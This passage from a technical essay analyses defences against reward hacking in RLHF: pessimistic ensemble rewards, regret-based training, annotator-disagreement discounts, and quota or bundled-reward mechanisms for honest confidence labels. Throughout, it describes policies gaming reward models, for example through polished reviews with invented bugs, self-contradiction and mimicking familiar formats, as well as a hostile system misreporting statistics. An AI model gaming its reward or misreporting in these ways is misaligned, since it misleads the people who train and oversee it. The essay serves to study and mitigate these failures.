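As $\beta$ grows without limit, the penalty for deviating becomes too large for the adversary, and the pessimistic reward approaches the plain average. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the reward approaches the lowest value that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score from any member. Developers were already using the average and the minimum, as well as a third rule that subtracts a chosen multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of their formula.

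The normal approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and two score it at −1. The average is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the exact formula gives −0.68, but the normal version gives −4.91, far below the score from any of the ten models. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members and normally distributed scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as a default, because a few models provide even less information about the finer shape of the distribution.

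They also present the coefficient $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled choice that developers don't have to tune. But the $\beta$ in the adversary's problem measures caution about the reward, while the $\beta$ in the training objective measures how closely the policy should stay to its starting point. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity. The derivation therefore gives the form of the penalty but doesn't determine its size.

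Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower reward either. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. The result is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, or $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution, so uncertainty raises the reward. The best argument for marking down uncertain answers is that training selects answers because they score well. If ten answers are all worth 1 and their predicted rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by 0.62 on average. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the average rises to 1.85.

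### A worked example and its weak point

Take $\beta=0.5$, so that the normal formula simply subtracts the variance. The figures are illustrative.

| Answer | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with an unfamiliar proof | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary review | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.34 |
| Polished review with an invented bug | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.49 |

The pessimistic reward subtracts 1.44 from the score of the review with the proof and 0.16 from that of the ordinary review, which reverses their order. If both reviews were equally likely before training and the training penalty uses the same $\beta$, training on the plain average makes the review with the proof 2.7 times as likely as the ordinary one, while training on the pessimistic reward makes the ordinary review 4.8 times as likely as the one with the proof. The order reverses whenever the $\beta$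 in the pessimistic reward is below 1.28.

The method fails on the third answer because all the ensemble members learned from the same ratings, and the raters mistook detailed warnings for accurate ones. The models therefore agree on a score of about 2.5, and the penalty is only 0.01, although the true value of the review is 0.

The pessimistic reward makes this case worse. Training with the plain average makes the review with the invented bug 7.4 times as likely as the ordinary review, and training with the pessimistic reward makes it about 10 times as likely. Compared with the review containing the proof, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 47. The penalty lowers the competing answers' scores, which were uncertain, but hardly corrects the error the models share. Adding more models trained on the same ratings won't help. Developers would need ratings with different errors, for instance from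 people who ran the code.

### Do variance penalties work?

Most experiments in this area follow a design that Leo Gao and colleagues used in 2023. A strong "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. It labels the comparisons used to train a weaker reward model, and later scores the policy trained with the weaker model. Gao and colleagues found that the weaker model's scores kept rising during policy training, while the gold model's scores peaked and then fell.

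Hahami and colleagues summarize two other groups' tests of ensembles from around the same time. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty, and found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that an ensemble's members could share failures. Taking the lowest score could do worse than averaging if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

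More recent results are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of the time that the gold model preferred the trained model's answer to a human-written one.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Ensemble with variance penalty | Sign-based weights |
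|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

Training with the variance penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests. It did better on both instruction tests, where ordinary training made the models worse, but the penalized models performed only about as well as they had before training. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ensembles because each had three members smaller than the single reward model, but larger members did not improve the result for Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble figures come from a single training run.

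The last column is the new method from this paper. It starts from the fact that training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. An error in the reward model does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average. For each answer $j$, the method calculates how far the final weights of the reward model would have to move to change its side:

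$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the answer's reward minus the group average, $h_j$ is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the reward model, and $\bar h$ is the group's average of those lists. Training multiplies the answer's influence by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and an answer scores 0.6 above average. If $h_j$ is at a distance of 2 from $\bar h$, $\Delta_j$ is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the answer's influence falls by a third. If the distance is 8, $\Delta_j$ is 0.6/8 = 0.075 and the multiplier is −0.33, so training makes the answer slightly less likely despite its high score.

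This method had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The exception was the 1.5B summaries, where a method that discourages answers unlike those in the training data reached 78.3%. The gains were largest when the reward model had little preference data. The method still needed the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When that penalty was cut to a tenth of its usual weight, quality collapsed whether or not the method was used.

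### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Caution can also be excessive because it protects against the wrong loss. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) let an adversary shift the predicted rewards up to a fixed limit, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into another). Standard robust training chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, whereas their method chooses the one with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the gap between its value and that of the best policy under the same shifted rewards.

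Suppose two answers have predicted rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, and an adversary can shift the rewards by 2 in total. A policy that maximizes its worst-case value gives each answer half the time, because the adversary would take 2 off whichever answer the policy favoured. That value is 0.75. The even split doesn't reflect the first answer's higher score. A policy that minimizes regret gives the first answer 62.5% of the time. At worst it falls 0.94 short of the best policy, compared with 1.25 for the even split.

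The calculation needs an approximation when the number of possible answers is realistic. In practice, the method adds a bonus to sampled answers that score well but that the policy is unlikely to produce. It therefore guards against errors by spreading the policy's probability over good candidates instead of marking them down.

The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from an open dataset and judged it with a second reward model. The best scores during training, measured as improvements over the starting model, were:

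| Training method | Highest score from the second reward model |
|---|---|
| Minimizing worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Maximizing worst-case value | 0.79 |

GRPO and PPO are two standard training algorithms. The two robust methods had the same information about the budget, so the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 is good evidence that the choice of worst case matters. Wang and colleagues also proved that if the reward model ranks the answers to a prompt correctly, minimizing regret gives a true value at least as high as the standard robust method does. But a shared error makes the ranking wrong, so the proof doesn't cover that case. The scores are also peak values, which a developer could find only with a trusted judge, and the method already uses a stronger reward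 model to set its budget.

### Discounting what annotators disagree about

None of these methods directly uses the variation in people's ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does, by dividing the estimated value $\mu$ of an action:

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

In this formula, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between annotators. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 2, so the divisor is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$.

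In the main tests, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that falsely offered a reward of 4. On the smallest grid, an ordinary learner visited the trap 16.2 times per episode late in training, while an agent with the full discount almost never did. Discounting only for ensemble disagreement reduced visits to 4, and only for annotator disagreement to 9. Agents that measured both types of disagreement but did not change the reward still made 13.5 visits, so most of the reduction came from the discount itself.

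The "annotators" were three random-number generators. One was designed to be much noisier at traps than elsewhere, so disagreement among the three identified the traps. Real raters might instead agree that a trap looks attractive. Some results are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes the agent as reaching the goal, but its true return of −4.0 equals the penalty for using all 40 permitted steps without getting there. For the largest grid, the paper reports 10 trap visits in one comparison and 274 in another.

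Division has another problem when the rewards come from human comparisons, because shifting every reward by the same amount can change which answer wins. The example's proof review and ordinary review, with averages of 2.0 and 1.5, get discounted values of 0.91 and 1.07 if their standard deviations supply all the uncertainty. Subtracting 10 from both averages doesn't change the comparisons they predict, but the discounted values become −3.6 and −6.1, so the more uncertain proof review wins. The pessimistic reward $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ avoids this problem because subtracting 10 from every reward lowers every result by 10.

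### Evidence from people

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, come closest to testing real raters. Their reward model describes each answer with a few non-negative factors and treats the factors' strengths and weights as uncertain. They intend this to make the model ignore misleading features such as length. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, which they describe as human annotations, it predicted 74.2% of unseen choices, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a set of difficult pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

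They then used a larger version to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. Two experts compared its answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts, without knowing which was which. On average they preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%, and called the rest ties. One expert called 3 pairs ties and the other 15, so they differed in how readily they chose a winner. The comparison shows that training helped, but not that it helped more than an ordinary reward model would have. It is also stronger evidence for learning better features than for subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

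| Work | Source of the reward | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | Reward model trained on a gold model's choices | The gold model |
| Wang and colleagues, regret method | An adapted open reward model | A second reward model |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* | Simulated environments and annotators | The simulator's hidden true reward or a reference level of performance |
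| Duan and colleagues | Preference data described as human | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two experts |

Researchers can use a gold model to test whether a policy exploits the gap between two models, but not to learn what happens when the human raters were fooled or unsure.

### Protecting the worst-off raters

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a similar name and also optimizes for a worst case, but it addresses disagreement about values. It fits a separate reward $r_g$ for each group of raters $g$ and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the objective is

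$$\max_\pi\,\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose one group values answer X at 3 and answer Y at 0, another values X at 0 and Y at 3, and both value answer Z at 1. A rule that scores each answer by its lowest value would choose Z. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the average value for the worst-off group, so it would give X half the time and Y half the time, for an average of 1.5 per group. A group's high value for one answer can therefore offset its low value for another.

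As a developer collects more comparisons, the models in an ensemble usually agree more, so the ensemble's pessimistic reward approaches their average. MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, would still protect the worst-off group even if the developer knew every group's rewards exactly. It doesn't protect anyone from an error that all the groups share.

### What caution can cost

Marking down uncertain answers could make a policy bland, because the reward for unusual answers is the hardest to predict. Worst-case training scored low in the experiments, which is consistent with this, but the scores don't measure blandness. Ordinary training can also make answers more uniform, for instance if raters prefer a certain style.

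The larger problem may be that marking down uncertain answers keeps them uncertain. If more ratings confirmed that the review with a proof deserves 2.0 and cut its standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.4, its pessimistic reward would rise from 0.56 to 1.84, above the 1.34 for the ordinary review. But a policy trained on the lower reward rarely writes such reviews, so raters who see only its answers have few chances to rate one. A developer can avoid this by sending some uncertain answers to raters without giving the policy a high reward for them.

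Disagreement between raters can also be mistaken for uncertainty, even though every rater may be sure of her judgment. If half the raters value answer X at 3 and the other half at 0, and a developer treats this spread as uncertainty, the exact formula with $\beta=0.5$ reduces X's reward from an average of 1.5 to 0.35. Answer Z, which everyone values at 1, then scores higher. Choosing Z could be a reasonable compromise for a single answer that everyone will read, but it is a poor one if the system could give each user the answer they prefer. The members of an ensemble trained on plenty of data from both groups might instead all predict the average of 1.5.

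A cautious reward model can penalize uncertainty that raters have already penalized. Suppose a new kind of review has between a 40% and a 90% chance of being good, and a familiar kind has a known 55% chance. A rater who goes by the midpoint scores the new kind at 0.65, and a rater who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case scores it at 0.60. Both scores beat the familiar kind's 0.55. If the reward model then subtracts 0.09 for uncertainty about the new kind, the first rater's score falls to 0.56, still above 0.55, but the second rater's falls to 0.51. Neither form of caution would have reversed the order alone. Nobody knows how often this happens with real ratings. If raters are ambiguity-seeking, the penalty could instead cancel part of an inflated score.

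Finally, a pessimistic reward gives the policy a new way to game it, by making the reward model more certain. In the worked example, lowering the reward model's standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.4 raises the reward by 1.28, even if the average prediction stays at 2.0. The policy might do this by placing a familiar summary around the proof or imitating the layout of highly rated reviews. Similarly, an assured tone gets higher ratings from an ambiguity-averse rater.

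The method of Ono and colleagues has a related bias. If two answers score equally far above the group average, the one whose internal description is further from the group's has less influence on training, so good answers that resemble the others gain an advantage. The same weighting also slows the removal of unusual bad answers. It is not yet known whether policies learn to exploit these biases. A developer could check by having experts rate samples at regular intervals during training. If the ensemble's disagreement kept falling while the expert ratings stayed flat, the policy would probably be learning to produce answers that look familiar to the ensemble.

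## Linking rewards across tasks

Pessimistic rewards are set separately for each answer, whereas linking makes the reward on one task depend on results or reports on other tasks. Linking can mean three different things. A quota fixes how often an agent may give each report, a bundled reward is a single verdict on many tasks, and a hedge combines uncertain payoffs so that one is high when another is low.

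### How a quota can make reports honest

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and can attach the label "high confidence" to any answer. If raters reward the label, the system gains by attaching it to every answer. Under a quota of 50, it has to choose which answers get the label.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) showed that quotas can reveal information people would otherwise distort. In one example, two people choose between two options, and each may care about the result a little or a lot. When they disagree, the person who cares more should get their way. A single decision can't reveal who that is, because both would claim to care a lot. With two decisions, each person can be limited to one such claim, so they have to say which decision matters more to them and have no reason to lie.

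The general mechanism links $K$ copies of the same decision problem. In each copy, an agent's preferences are one of a limited number of types. If agent $i$ has type $u$ with probability $P_i(u)$, the agent must report that type in exactly that share of the problems:

$$\#\{k:\hat u_i^k=u\}=K\,P_i(u)\quad\text{for every type } u$$

Here $\hat u_i^k$ is the type that agent $i$ reports on problem $k$, and $\#$ denotes a count of problems. The principal rounds the quota if it isn't a whole number, then applies the target decision rule to every problem as if the reports were true.

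Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that this works without payments as $K$ grows, provided that the target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one agent better off on average without making another worse off. In at least one equilibrium, the share of false reports and the chance of a wrong decision on any problem both shrink towards zero. In every equilibrium, the agents' average utilities approach those under the target rule. The gains from collusion also vanish, though this requires some adjustments to the mechanism when there are more than two agents.

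The proof has two parts. First, with many problems, the actual mix of types is usually close to the expected mix, so the quota forces few lies. Second, the quota fixes how often an agent gives each report, so the agent can only shuffle reports between problems. If the target rule is efficient, no shuffle can help the agent. Otherwise, the principal could build that shuffle into the rule and make the agent better off without hurting the others, who would face the same mix of reports.

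The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The principal must know how common each type is. Agents must know their own preferences, which can't depend on what other agents know. Preferences must be independent across agents and problems, and an agent's total utility must be the sum of the utilities from the separate problems.

Even when these assumptions hold, a quota forces some errors. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of deserving the label, the number that deserve it in a batch of 100 will differ from 50 by about 4 on average. In a batch of 10,000, the average difference is about 40, so the share of forced errors falls from 4% to 0.4%. This fits the general $1/\sqrt K$ rate that Jackson and Sonnenschein give.

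A quota based on the long-run share of reliable answers can be far off if reliability is not independent across the questions in a batch. Suppose all 100 questions in each batch concern one unfamiliar program, and the system reliably answers either 30 or 70 of them, with equal probability. The long-run share is 50%, but a quota of 50 is off by 20 in every batch.

### The 2022 correction

According to the original theorem, agents would lie only as often as the quota forced them to. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* that this can fail when there are more than two types.

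Their counterexample can be restated with confidence labels. Suppose a system must use "high", "medium" and "low" once each on three answers, but two of the answers deserve "high" and the other deserves "medium". The system can meet the quota with one lie, by labeling a high-confidence answer "low". It may instead choose two smaller lies, labeling that answer "medium" and the medium-confidence answer "low".

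Suppose a correct label is worth 10 to the system, "medium" on a high-confidence answer is worth 8, "low" on a medium-confidence answer is worth 7, and "low" on a high-confidence answer is worth 0. Over three answers, the system gets 20 (0 + 10 + 10) if its only lie is to label a high-confidence answer "low". It gets 25 (8 + 7 + 10) if it tells two lies, labeling the high-confidence answer "medium" and a medium-confidence answer "low".

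Ball and colleagues therefore loosened the bound to allow up to $n-1$ times the minimum number of lies, where $n$ is the number of types. With two types the bound is unchanged, and with three it allows up to twice as many lies. The share of false reports still falls towards zero as the number of problems grows, so the theorem holds with the looser bound.

### What the label must be worth

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem, which applies to efficient rules, does not directly cover the system with 100 answers. With only one agent, an efficient rule is one that maximizes that agent's utility, and for this system that means giving every answer the label.

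*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) analyzes a broader class of rules that includes this case. One example is a university grading curve, under which an instructor who would like to give every student an A has to decide which students get one. The quota works in the limit if and only if the target rule is "cyclically monotone", meaning that an agent can't gain on average by swapping reports between types.

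For two types, this condition is easy to state. Let $a$ be the extra reward the system gets from labelling a reliable answer, and $b$ the extra reward from labelling an unreliable one. If it puts $m$ of its 50 labels on reliable answers, its total gain is

$$am+b(50-m)=50b+(a-b)m$$

The total rises with $m$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$. The table assumes that exactly 50 of the 100 answers are reliable.

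| Gain per label on a reliable answer, $a$ | Gain per label on an unreliable answer, $b$ | Total if all 50 labels are true | Total if all 50 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 150 |

When the two gains are equal, the system gains nothing by choosing true labels over false ones, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but so is any other way of placing the labels. When $b$ is the larger gain, the quota makes the system put its labels on exactly the wrong answers.

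That last case is quite plausible. The label may add little to an answer a rater can easily check and much more to one she can't, so it could benefit the system most where it is most misleading.

Spot checks can change this, and a quota makes weak checks more effective. Suppose the label adds 1 to the reward for any answer, and the developer verifies 5% of labels and subtracts 2 for each false one it finds. A false label adds 0.9 on average, and a true one adds 1. Without a quota, the system would still label everything, because even a false label raises the reward on average. The developer would need a penalty above 20 to prevent false labels. With a quota of 50, the system does best by labelling the reliable answers, because each false label takes the place of a true one that is worth slightly more.

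A developer could give raters a quota too, such as letting them mark only 25 of 100 comparisons as "much better". That could recover some of the information about preference strength that a forced choice discards. Multi-task peer prediction, a method for paying raters, also uses reports on many tasks, but it compares one rater's reports with another's instead of fixing how often raters can give each answer.

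### When nobody knows the right quota

To set a quota, the developer needs to know how many answers deserve the label, but a rater facing ambiguity may be able to say only that between 30% and 70% of such answers are reliable.

Suppose the developer sets the quota at 50. If only 30 answers are reliable, even a system that is as honest as the quota allows must put 20 labels on unreliable answers. If 70 are reliable, it must leave 20 of them unlabelled. More tasks don't help, because the same proportional error in the quota leads to 2,000 wrong labelling decisions in a batch of 10,000.

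The midpoint isn't always the best choice either. If a false label does three times as much harm as a missing one, a quota of 40 limits the worst-case harm to 30 units, compared with 60 for a quota of 50. A very cautious rater might recommend 30, the bottom of her range, which would avoid false labels from a system that prefers true ones but could leave 40 reliable answers unlabelled.

Ball and Kattwinkel derived a general limit on such errors. For a single agent and a cyclically monotone rule, there is an equilibrium in which

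$$\text{average decision error}\le (n-1)\,d$$

Here $n$ is the number of types and $d$ is the distance between the quota and the true frequencies, measured as the share of reports that would have to change for the two to match. With two labels and a quota off by 20 points, the limit is 20%, as in the example. On a five-point scale, a quota off by 5 points could lead to errors of up to 20%, because one false report can set off what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies".

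The result applies, for example, to doctors who prescribe opioids. If a doctor has many patients and a regulator's quota underestimates the need for medication by one percentage point, less than 2% of the patients will get the wrong prescription. A small mistake in the quota therefore does limited damage, but if the regulator can only estimate the need as between 30% and 70%, the mistake could be large.

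A better linking mechanism wouldn't solve the problem. Ball and Kattwinkel proved that no sequence of linking mechanisms can implement the same nontrivial rule for every distribution in an open range, even with a very large number of tasks. Quotas already give the best guarantee against a wrong estimate that any linking mechanism can.

If experts could tell which answers were reliable, they could check 2,500 randomly chosen answers and estimate the reliable share with a standard error of about one percentage point. But that share can change during training. If the system improves until 70% of its answers are reliable, a quota that was correct at 50% will hide the improvement.

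Uncertainty about the system's preferences is less of a problem. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, Frankel showed in 2014 that quota-like rules give the best worst-case result when a principal does not know the agent's preferences. The result assumes that the principal knows how often each state occurs and that both parties want higher actions in higher states. Zhou (2025) studies a wider class of cases in which a designer knows the distribution of some private information but not of the rest, such as how an agent trades off one dimension of a task against another. So a quota may still make sense when a developer doesn't know how much a system gains from the label, as long as the developer knows how often the label is true and the system gains more from true labels than from false ones.

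### Correct totals and wrong cases

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how bad the outcome can be when an AI system's objective is the opposite of its designer's. In the paper's example, the designer knows that a risky medical treatment works for 40% of a population. The designer gives the system an attribute that splits the population into groups of 60% and 40%, and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment.

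Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. The system instead reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. The overall rate matches what the designer knows:

$$0.6\times\tfrac23+0.4\times0=0.4$$

The designer treats anyone whose group has at least a 50% chance of benefiting, which here means everyone in the larger group. Nobody in that group needed treatment, and the people who did need it go untreated. If a correct treatment counts as 1 and an unnecessary one as −1, the average result is −0.6 per person. An honest report would have led to an average of 0.4, and treating nobody would have given 0.

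This check is looser than a quota on labels because it fixes the average need but not the share of people treated, which is 60% here. A strict quota of 40% would reduce the harm, but a hostile system could still fill it with people who didn't need treatment.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the system can influence. If only 25% of a population needs treatment, the designer could provide an attribute that separates 1% of people from the other 99%. The system can't make treatment look worthwhile for the larger group without contradicting the known rate, so it can cause at most 1% of people to be treated wrongly. But an honest system can then help only a few people. The protection also depends on the known rate being far from 50%. If half the population needs treatment, a dishonest report can lead the designer to treat either the 1% or the 99%.

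Their worst case assumes a system that knows the truth and wants to do harm. A policy trained on ratings may have no such aim, but it could still produce the same pattern if raters reward confidence most on the answers they are least able to check.

### One reward for many tasks

A principal can also link results by judging many tasks together and giving one reward for all of them. Economic models of repeated work under imperfect monitoring support this approach.

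Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who observe only imperfect signs of each other's behaviour. They found that faster reporting, lower interest rates and shorter periods between changes of action are equivalent under perfect monitoring but have different effects under imperfect monitoring. Delaying reports can help, because one threatened punishment can deter shirking in every period that the report covers.

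*Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) applies a similar idea to an employer who alone sees the quality of a worker's output. Effort costs the worker $c$ and raises the chance of high output from $q$ to $p$. If the employer kept the whole penalty for low output, she would gain by claiming that output was low, so part of the money has to be wasted or go to someone else. Some baseball clubs, for example, give players' fines to charity.

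Fuchs worked out how to waste as little as possible over a fixed number of periods. The worker gets no feedback until the end and pays a penalty only if output was low in every period. If a worker shirks once in $N$ periods, the chance of the penalty rises by

$$(1-q)(1-p)^{N-1}-(1-p)^N=(p-q)(1-p)^{N-1}$$

To make shirking unprofitable, this increase multiplied by the penalty $Z$ must be at least $c$. Without discounting, the smallest sufficient penalty and the expected waste when the worker always makes an effort are

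$$Z=\frac{c}{(p-q)(1-p)^{N-1}},\qquad (1-p)^N Z=\frac{c(1-p)}{p-q}$$

When an employer judges $N$ periods together, the total waste doesn't depend on $N$. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 per period and raises the chance of high output from 40% to 80%. An employer who judges five periods separately needs a penalty of 2.5 for each low output, which wastes 0.5 per period and 2.5 in total. Judging the five together wastes 0.5 in total. The penalty rises to about 1,560, but it applies only if all five outputs are low, and a worker who makes an effort in every period has a 0.032% chance of paying it.

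Feedback would weaken this contract. A worker who learned that one period had gone well would know that the penalty could no longer apply, and would have no reason to work in the remaining periods.

Such large penalties are also hard to impose. In a version without a fixed end, the employer can only threaten dismissal, and the worker can't lose more than the future value of the job. Suppose each period of effort produces a surplus of 1, with the other numbers unchanged. Reviewing the worker after every period wastes half the surplus and works if the parties value the next period at 83% or more of the current one. Reviewing every three periods wastes only about 17% but works only if that figure is at least about 99%. In the published version of the paper, Fuchs finds that longer review intervals are preferable but harder to implement.

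### What bundling would cost in training

Fuchs's saving comes from reducing the value that must be destroyed to keep the employer honest. It does not carry over directly to a trained policy, because a developer who gives a low reward neither destroys nor keeps any money. The argument applies more naturally to raters' pay. The reward also usually arrives after a policy in training has answered every task in a batch, so good feedback on one task doesn't reduce its effort on the others.

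Delayed feedback creates a different problem for a policy, which has to learn from rewards instead of reading a contract. With the penalty in the five-period example, a policy that always made an effort would be penalized once in about 3,100 bundles, and one that shirked on one task in every bundle would be penalized once in about 1,040. The policy would need a great many bundles to learn from this difference, whereas a worker who understands the contract can respond to the threat without ever being penalized.

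A developer could give less extreme rewards, such as the total score for ten answers. The best and worst of the ten would then receive the same reward. If the scores vary independently, the variance of each answer's reward is ten times as large as it would be with separate rewards, so training would need roughly ten times as many answers to learn the effect of a given choice as precisely. Bundling makes sense when quality can only be judged across the whole set, for instance when twenty code changes have to work together, but it is a poor way to get information that the developer could get by scoring each answer.

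Bundling can also magnify errors that affect several tasks at once. Suppose that in 1% of cases, a confused evaluator judges the output low in all five periods, whatever the worker did. With separate penalties, adjusted to keep effort worthwhile, the total waste rises from 2.5 to about 2.6. With one bundled penalty, it rises from 0.5 to about 16, because the worst sequence is no longer rare. The advantage of bundling depends on errors being independent across tasks, which they aren't when raters share a misunderstanding.

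### Hedging between uncertain payoffs

Combining tasks can also change how an ambiguity-averse rater values them. Take an event with a probability $p$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, and another pays 1 if it doesn't. Under the maxmin rule, the values are:

$$V(\text{bet for})=\min_p\,p=0.3$$

$$V(\text{bet against})=\min_p\,(1-p)=0.3$$

$$V(\text{both bets})=\min_p\,[\,p+(1-p)\,]=1$$

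The two bets are worth 0.3 each when she values them separately and 0.5 each when she values them together. The low probability that makes the first bet unattractive makes the second one attractive, so the two worst cases can't both occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model assumes, for the same reason, that people like mixtures of uncertain options.

Combining two bets on the same side does not raise their value. Their lowest combined value is $2\times0.3=0.6$, or 0.3 each. Under the smooth model, combining them can even lower their value. With an aversion coefficient of 10 and equal weight on the two ends of the range, a single bet is worth 0.37, but two bets on the same side are worth only 0.33 each because the rater has more at stake on the same unknown probability.

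The value of a hedge depends on the rater's attitude toward ambiguity. If the rater puts weight $\alpha$ on the worst case, each bet alone is worth $0.7-0.4\alpha$, so combining opposite bets adds $0.8\alpha-0.4$ to their total value, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is above one half. An ambiguity-seeking rater would prefer to value the bets separately. People who expect payment for one randomly chosen bet might also see a hedge if they consider the random choice and the bets together.

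Hedging could lead AI training to reward a policy for contradicting itself. Suppose a policy writes two reviews of the same program, one warning that users' sessions can get mixed up and the other saying they can't. Exactly one is right, so a maxmin rater who values the reviews as a pair gives them 0.5 each. If another policy gave the warning in both reviews, she would give them 0.3 each. When the true probability that the warning is correct is 50%, both policies are right half the time on average, but the one that contradicts itself gets more reward. This is only an illustration, and a developer could avoid the problem by scoring the reviews separately or penalizing contradictions.

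Most batches of tasks seem to share a source of uncertainty. If a rater doesn't know whether proofs in an unfamiliar style are reliable, she has the same doubt about all 100 proofs in a batch. By contrast, if 100 answers are independent and each has a known 50% chance of being good, the share of good answers has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so the batch is fairly predictable. When the proofs share a probability of being good that could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, having more of them doesn't reduce the rater's uncertainty about that probability unless somebody checks some of them.

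The same holds for bias. Let each rating contain an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an error common to all the ratings with standard deviation $\tau$. The error in the average of $n$ ratings has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, going from one rating to 100 reduces the error from 1.12 to 0.51. More ratings cannot bring it below 0.5. Shared rater bias does not average out across tasks. To cancel it, a developer would need tasks on which the bias works in opposite directions, or comparisons in which it affects both answers equally. For example, if raters overrate an assured tone, they could compare two answers with the same tone, but the developer would have to know about the bias already.

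### Linking in reinforcement learning

Jackson and Sonnenschein describe a quota over time, where an agent who has used up a report can't give it again. A policy that answers each prompt separately doesn't keep a running count of its reports. A developer could instead take a batch of 100 answers, count the confidence labels and lower the reward if the count differs from 50. Training would teach the policy a general rule for when to use the label rather than how to ration labels within a batch.

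The developer could achieve much the same result as a quota by subtracting an amount from the reward for each labelled answer and adjusting that amount until half the answers were labelled. This deduction acts as a payment, and Ball and Kattwinkel explain that the rules quotas can implement over many tasks are the same ones payments can implement on a single task. Economists use quotas where payments are impossible or undesirable, but a developer can subtract reward freely.

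A fixed penalty for each use of the label has an advantage over a quota when the share of reliable answers is unknown. Suppose the label adds 0.3 to the reward for a reliable answer and 0.2 for an unreliable one. With a penalty of 0.25, using the label increases the net reward only for reliable answers, whether there are 30 of them or 70. But the developer has to know the two gains to set the penalty, while a quota requires knowing the share. Neither method can separate the answers if the label adds as much reward to unreliable answers as to reliable ones.

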